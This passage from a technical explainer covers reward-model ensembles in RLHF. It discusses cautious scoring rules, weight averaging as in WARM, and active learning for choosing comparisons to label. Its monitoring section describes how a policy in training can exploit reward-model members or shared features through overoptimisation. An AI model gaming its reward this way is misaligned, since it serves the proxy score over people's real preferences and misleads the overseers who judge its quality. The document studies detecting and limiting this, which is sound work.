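A cautious rule has little to correct when optimisation is light. With a strong KL penalty or a small n, the policy's answers stay close to familiar ones, on which the members mostly agree. The rule has more to correct when labels are noisy, because noisy labels made the members in the Coste study disagree more from the start, and the mean was then easier to exploit.

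For members on a shared network, the mean is a reasonable baseline, and a cautious rule is worth using only if it beats the mean in a trial run. If the members are linear output heads, their mean is equivalent to a single linear head, because the average of w₁·z, …, w_k·z equals w̄·z, where z is the network's shared features and w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. Any benefit over a single head has to come from using the heads' disagreement.

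### Good answers that look unfamiliar

Members can disagree about an answer because it is better than anything in the training data. Suppose an unusually short and clear explanation has a true quality of 4, and the members score it 6.0, 4.0 and 2.0. The mean is correct at 4.0, but the minimum and the lower confidence bound with c = 1 are both 2.0, about the same as for the merely decent answer A.

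When the ensemble penalises a good answer, best-of-n loses that one answer. In PPO the loss can build up, because the policy produces penalised answers less often and so has fewer chances to learn from the good ones among them. Coste and colleagues warn that using the ensemble's minimum can lower performance for this reason, which may also explain the low average of the variance-aware policies in the 2024 GPT-2 experiment.

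A developer can measure over-caution by collecting pairs like A and B, where the mean ranks one answer higher and the cautious rule ranks the other higher. If people agree with the mean on most of these pairs, the penalty is too strong. The pairs should come from the policy in training, since answers from the original preference data are mostly similar to those the ensemble was trained on. A milder rule than the minimum is to average the lowest two of five scores, so that a single low score doesn't determine the result.

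### Monitoring a training run

The following routine costs little compared with PPO itself:

1. Before training, choose a few hundred prompts that the policy will not train on. Sample several answers to each from the starting policy, score them with every member, and record the average reward and the spread of the centred scores.
2. Repeat this with new answers every few hundred steps.
3. Score the same answers with a reward model that plays no part in the training reward and has a different base model.
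4. Record how often each member supplies the minimum.
5. Save the policy regularly, and have people compare answers from different saved versions. Choose the final version from these comparisons, not from the training reward.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and disagreement both rise | The policy is exploiting some members, or has found good unfamiliar answers | Have people judge the answers with most disagreement |
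| Reward rises, disagreement stays flat | Real improvement, or an error that all members share | Compare with the outside reward model and with people |
| Reward rises, outside score falls | Overoptimisation | Return to an earlier version |
| One member nearly always supplies the minimum | An offset or a faulty member | Centre the scores again and check that member's accuracy |
| Reward is flat and answers become alike | Too much caution | Reduce the penalty |

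Low disagreement between ensemble members is not independent evidence that a policy is behaving well if the policy was trained with a variance penalty, because the penalty is meant to keep disagreement low. In the noisy-label PPO runs of Coste and colleagues, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty.

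Keeping one output head out of the reward can reveal that the policy is exploiting quirks of the other heads, but not that it is exploiting the features all the heads share. The outside model in step 3 therefore needs its own network.

Limits on the KL divergence do not transfer well between studies. Coste and colleagues estimated it in PPO as the average of half the squared log ratio between the new and old probabilities. If that log ratio were 20 for every answer, the ordinary estimate, which averages the log ratio itself, would be 20 and theirs would be 200. A developer who copies a stopping point from a paper should check which formula the paper used.

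### Averaging weights instead of scores

A developer who wants only the benefits of averaging can merge the reward models into one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, do this in three steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model, with an output head that has already had some training on its features.
2. Fine-tune each one separately, with a different data order and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. The models can also start from different checkpoints of the same instruction-tuning run.
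3. Average the weights of all the models, and use the resulting network as the reward model.

Training takes as much computation as it does for a full-copy ensemble, but the merged model needs only one network's memory and computation to run. Averaging the weights works because fine-tuning from a common starting point leaves the models close enough that the weights between them also give good predictions, whereas averaging two arbitrary networks would normally produce nonsense.

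Merging also reduces the influence of features that few of the models learned. In a simplified model by Ramé and colleagues, if a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, averaging their scores scales it by p, but averaging their weights scales it by p², because both the network and the output head have to use it. Merging therefore scales a feature learned in 90% of runs by 0.81 and one learned in 20% of runs by 0.04. Rare features are often those a model uses to memorise wrong labels. With 25% of the labels flipped, merged models fit fewer of the wrong labels than ensembles with averaged scores did, and were more accurate on new kinds of summaries by less than one percentage point.

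A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues note, for example, that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the merged model will too. Merging therefore does not help with answers like C.

The method was tested on policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. As training continued, the score from a larger control reward model rose and then collapsed. Merging more reward models delayed the collapse. The best policy came from merging six, and it beat a policy trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Merging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. The same language model labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so any bias in its labels counted as correct.

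Merging two models also did better than averaging the scores of two, but Ramé and colleagues did not train policies on larger score ensembles because of the computation required. The result therefore does not show that six merged models would beat six scores combined by averaging or by a cautious rule. They acknowledge that merging leaves no disagreement between models to penalise or monitor, and that models with different architectures or base models cannot be merged.

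Adapters can also be merged by averaging the products B₁A₁, …, B_kA_k and adding the result to the shared weights, which gives one network that needs one pass. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives a different result, because multiplying the averages also pairs each member's B with the other members' A. A developer could use the merged network to provide rewards during training and keep the separate adapters, which take little space, to occasionally measure disagreement on saved answers.

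Hahami and colleagues list other recent methods that add caution using a single network: reward models fine-tuned to be pessimistic, models that predict a whole distribution of rewards so that the policy can optimise its lower end, and policy objectives with pessimism built in. Together with the Bayesian linear head, these weaken the case for running several members just to get an uncertainty estimate. Hahami and colleagues' own account is theoretical, and it clarifies the choice between rules without showing which works best. No published study appears to have compared the mean, the minimum and the penalties across output heads, adapters and full copies using the same data and amount of policy training.

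## Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label

Human labels are expensive, while scoring answers takes little compute. Active learning aims to spend a developer's limited labeling budget on the comparisons that would improve the reward model most. If ensemble members disagree about which of two answers people prefer, a label is evidence about which members are right.

### The loop

ActiveUltraFeedback, the system that Melikidze and colleagues built, works through 64 prompts at a time:

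1. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
2. Twenty output heads on one frozen reward model score all the answers.
3. A selection rule uses the mean and standard deviation of these scores to pick two answers to each prompt.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better. In the experiments, the judge was a language model with 235 billion parameters.
5. The output heads train for 100 steps on the labels collected so far, and the loop starts again with new prompts.

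A frozen shared network suits this loop because scoring takes one pass per answer and the output heads can train on stored representations. With about 61,000 prompts, the loop repeats about 950 times. At 64 pairs per step, the output heads train on about 6 million pairs, equivalent to 100 epochs of the final dataset. With adapters, each of those pairs would need new forward and backward passes for every member.

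Melikidze and colleagues estimate 32 GPU hours for the loop itself, 600 for generating the answers and 600 for judging them. They judged all 30 answers in advance to compare selection rules. Judging only the two selected answers would take about 40 hours.

Pairs selected by disagreement are not a random sample, so a developer who wants to estimate accuracy or calibration also needs labels for some randomly chosen pairs.

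### Disagreement and near ties

A simpler rule is to label the pair whose predicted preference is closest to one half, which requires only one reward model. In this made-up case with three members, the two rules choose different pairs:

| Pair | Members' probabilities that people prefer A | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected information from a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | Under 0.001 bits |
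| 2 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.24 bits |

The last column is the mutual information, the same measure of diversity as in the Hydra Ensemble study. The simpler rule selects pair 1, but the members all predict that people are evenly split on it, so the label would be nearly random. Choosing by disagreement selects pair 2, where a label helps to show whether the third member is wrong.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* gives a real example in which the prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative. Among pairs drawn from 16 answers, the members disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral." The output heads had not yet been trained, so their disagreement came from random starting weights and mainly reflected how differently the network represented the two answers. Early in the loop, choosing by disagreement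 may therefore do little more than pick dissimilar answers.

Near ties are also hard for people to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that selecting comparisons by average entropy has this problem, and says that selecting them by information gain leads to easier questions. It also warns against labelling behaviour that the policy may never produce. Selecting by disagreement alone does not prevent this.

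### Looking for the best answer

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* was an early demonstration that an ensemble of output heads can save labels. It put ten small multi-layer heads on a frozen Gemini Nano model, which generated 100 answers to each prompt. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choices. The study compared four ways of picking two answers:

- **Passive selection** takes two answers at random.
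- **Boltzmann exploration** favours answers to which a single reward model gives high scores.
- **Infomax** takes the pair for which the members' preference probabilities have the highest variance.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks a member at random and takes its favourite answer, then picks members at random until one has a different favourite.

The researchers tested each resulting reward model by having it choose the best of 100 new answers and measuring how often the simulator preferred that choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. Double Thompson sampling matched the win rate that passive selection reached with 30,000 labels, using about a tenth as many. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, so the gain did not come only from comparing better answers. Adding members beyond about ten made little difference.

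Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it uses labels to resolve uncertainty that doesn't affect which answer is best. For example, it may compare two bad answers, whereas double Thompson sampling compares answers that at least one member ranks first.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* nevertheless used the infomax rule successfully, with 100 ensemble members and a policy that trained as the labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, it matched a method that used 200,000 labels on the starting policy's answers. Part of this saving came from updating the policy during labelling, but choosing pairs also contributed, since a control that updated the policy and used random pairs had a lower win rate. Infomax may have worked better here because the policy's answers kept improving, which left fewer bad pairs to ask about, but the study did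 not test this. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels by extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

### Selection rules in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues tested infomax and double Thompson sampling against two new rules meant to select pairs of answers with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each answer from that answer's interval and picks the answer with the highest score, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the upper bound of one answer's interval and the lower bound of the other's.

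They used each rule to build a dataset from the UltraFeedback prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it in two ways. One version was a policy trained with DPO and tested on four benchmarks, and the other was a reward model tested on RewardBench 2. The gains in the table are over the untrained model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Selection rule | Judge's average score (1–5), preferred and rejected | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
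|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 3.67 and 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 and 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 and 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Judge's best and worst of 30 | 4.93 and 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

DPO worked better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule than with 60,000 random pairs. Infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice. Double Thompson sampling mostly paired two good answers, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from. Infomax mostly chose answers from small, erratic models.

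These results support choosing pairs with a large quality gap more than they support choosing pairs by disagreement. Pairing the answers the judge scored highest and lowest uses no uncertainty estimate, yet it did about as well as the new rules. That method requires the judge to score all 30 answers, but a developer could avoid this by pairing the answers with the highest and lowest mean reward across the output heads. The study did not test that rule, so it cannot show whether using the spread of the heads' scores helped.

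The poor results for infomax and double Thompson sampling do not contradict *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, because the two studies implemented the rules differently. The earlier study kept each member's scores together across all the answers. ActiveUltraFeedback reduces the 20 scores for each answer to an interval, and its version of Thompson sampling draws from each interval independently. Separate intervals don't show whether the heads' scores for two answers rise and fall together, so using them can overstate the uncertainty about the pair.

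The reward model gains also look less reliable than the DPO gains. In a check with five random seeds, the average reward model gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 for random choice in the main experiment. The DPO gains looked more stable, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. Melikidze and colleagues chose the settings for each active rule from a grid of 12 combinations, using results on the evaluation benchmarks, while random choice had no settings to tune. The main results may therefore be partly due to luck, although the seed check may have used settings tuned for DPO.

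### Labelling the steps of a solution

In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose what to label by combining disagreement with how close the predictions were to one half. Their process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct, had several output heads on a shared 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained the network and the heads together, with an anchoring penalty on the heads.

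They requested labels for a solution if either of two conditions held at any step up to the first predicted error:

- the mean probability that the step was correct lay between 0.05 and 0.95;
- the standard deviation across the heads was above 0.005.

The second threshold is only half a percentage point, so the heads must often have agreed very closely. Using both conditions still worked better than using either alone, which suggests that small disagreements carried some information that the mean did not.

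The researchers started with 100,000 solutions and used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to label the selected ones. Trained on half of the labels, the process reward model reached an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. This matched the score from training on all the labels and was 3.3 points higher than the score from the same number of randomly selected labels. Performance rose with the number of heads up to about 32.

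Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds based on ProcessBench results, but most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection. The random baseline was an intermediate point in the run on all the data, so it may understate what a complete run on half the data could achieve.

In a larger experiment with a better control, the reward model sorted about 1.06 million solutions and kept 563,000 as uncertain. Training on 256,000 of the uncertain solutions gave consistently better results than using 256,000 drawn from the whole collection. These labels mark whether a step is correct, not which of two answers people prefer, so the size of the saving may not carry over to ordinary reward models.

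### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues, who sent uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, estimated uncertainty with a single model, not an ensemble. The model takes both answers as input and predicts which one people prefer. Its uncertainty estimate grows as a pair's representation moves away from the training data. The formula is essentially the same as for the Bayesian linear head, applied to random non-linear features of the pair.

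The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two reward model benchmarks:

| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 68.0 |
| 42–44%, chosen at random | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| 42–44%, most uncertain | 91.6 | 81.9 |
| All | 92.3 | 88.1 |

The judge took longer on each uncertain pair, but choosing these pairs still gave higher accuracy in less total time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9% of pairs took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending a random 24% took 361 seconds and gave 88.2%. The benefit for policies was smaller. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, was 28.1% without a judge. Sending the judge about 18% of pairs during training raised it to 28.5% when the pairs were chosen at random and 29.8% when they were chosen by uncertainty.

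More linear output heads on the same features would add little to such a formula. Adapters or full copies could add disagreement about the features. Their extra forward passes would matter less here, since the judge generates long reasoning for each pair. Xu and colleagues, who did not test an ensemble, object to ensembles because of prompt-dependent offsets, but these cancel when each member's rewards for two responses to the same prompt are subtracted.

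They also did not compare their method with sending the judge the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to one half. They argue that a judge can do little about pairs on which people are split. But in the Formenti study, choosing pairs this way found more errors than choosing them by disagreement, so it is a baseline worth including.

The policy update uses the judge's verdicts directly, but the reward model is not trained on them. Adding them to the reward model's training data would turn the method into active learning.

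### Why full copies showed no benefit

Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons with an ensemble of full copies was no better than choosing at random. Their study differs from the later ones in several ways that might explain this result, but there are counterexamples to most of these explanations.

They could use their ensemble to choose only from existing comparisons, and they warn that new pairs might have been more informative. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, 100 answers to a prompt gave 4,950 possible pairs. But Duan and colleagues also selected from a fixed collection, and still halved the number of labels.

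Gleave and Irving suspect that noise in the human labels varied enough between pairs to hide epistemic uncertainty when they selected near ties. Selection can still help when labels are noisy. It did in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, where the simulator gave the same label twice only about 62% of the time. But that noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and human noise may not. All the positive results described here used labels from models, so they don't show how much selection helps with human labels.

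**The starting model.** Even when trained on all the comparisons, their 417-million-parameter model agreed with the human labels only 62% of the time, so choosing the 4,096 comparisons better could improve accuracy only slightly. The later studies mostly used models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. ActiveUltraFeedback also started from a finished reward model, but *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* did not, so that advantage is not essential.

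Choosing the comparisons with the highest variance failed for the full copies but worked in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, so the selection rule alone does not explain the difference. The version of Thompson sampling used with the full copies also had a weakness, because it looked for the highest reward across different posts, where prompt-dependent offsets can decide the choice. Double Thompson sampling instead compares answers to the same prompt.

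Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on comparisons similar to those in the pool, which a random sample already represents well. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* measured whether the reward model could find an unusually good answer among 100, and random pairs are less suitable training data for that task. ActiveUltraFeedback shows a similar contrast, with large gains for DPO and uncertain ones for reward model accuracy. The process reward model is again an exception, because its accuracy did improve.

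These results do not show that disagreement among output heads is better for choosing comparisons than disagreement among full copies. No published study appears to have tested both in the same labeling loop. A fair test would use the same candidate answers and human labels for both, and would include random choice and a rule that uses only the mean scores.
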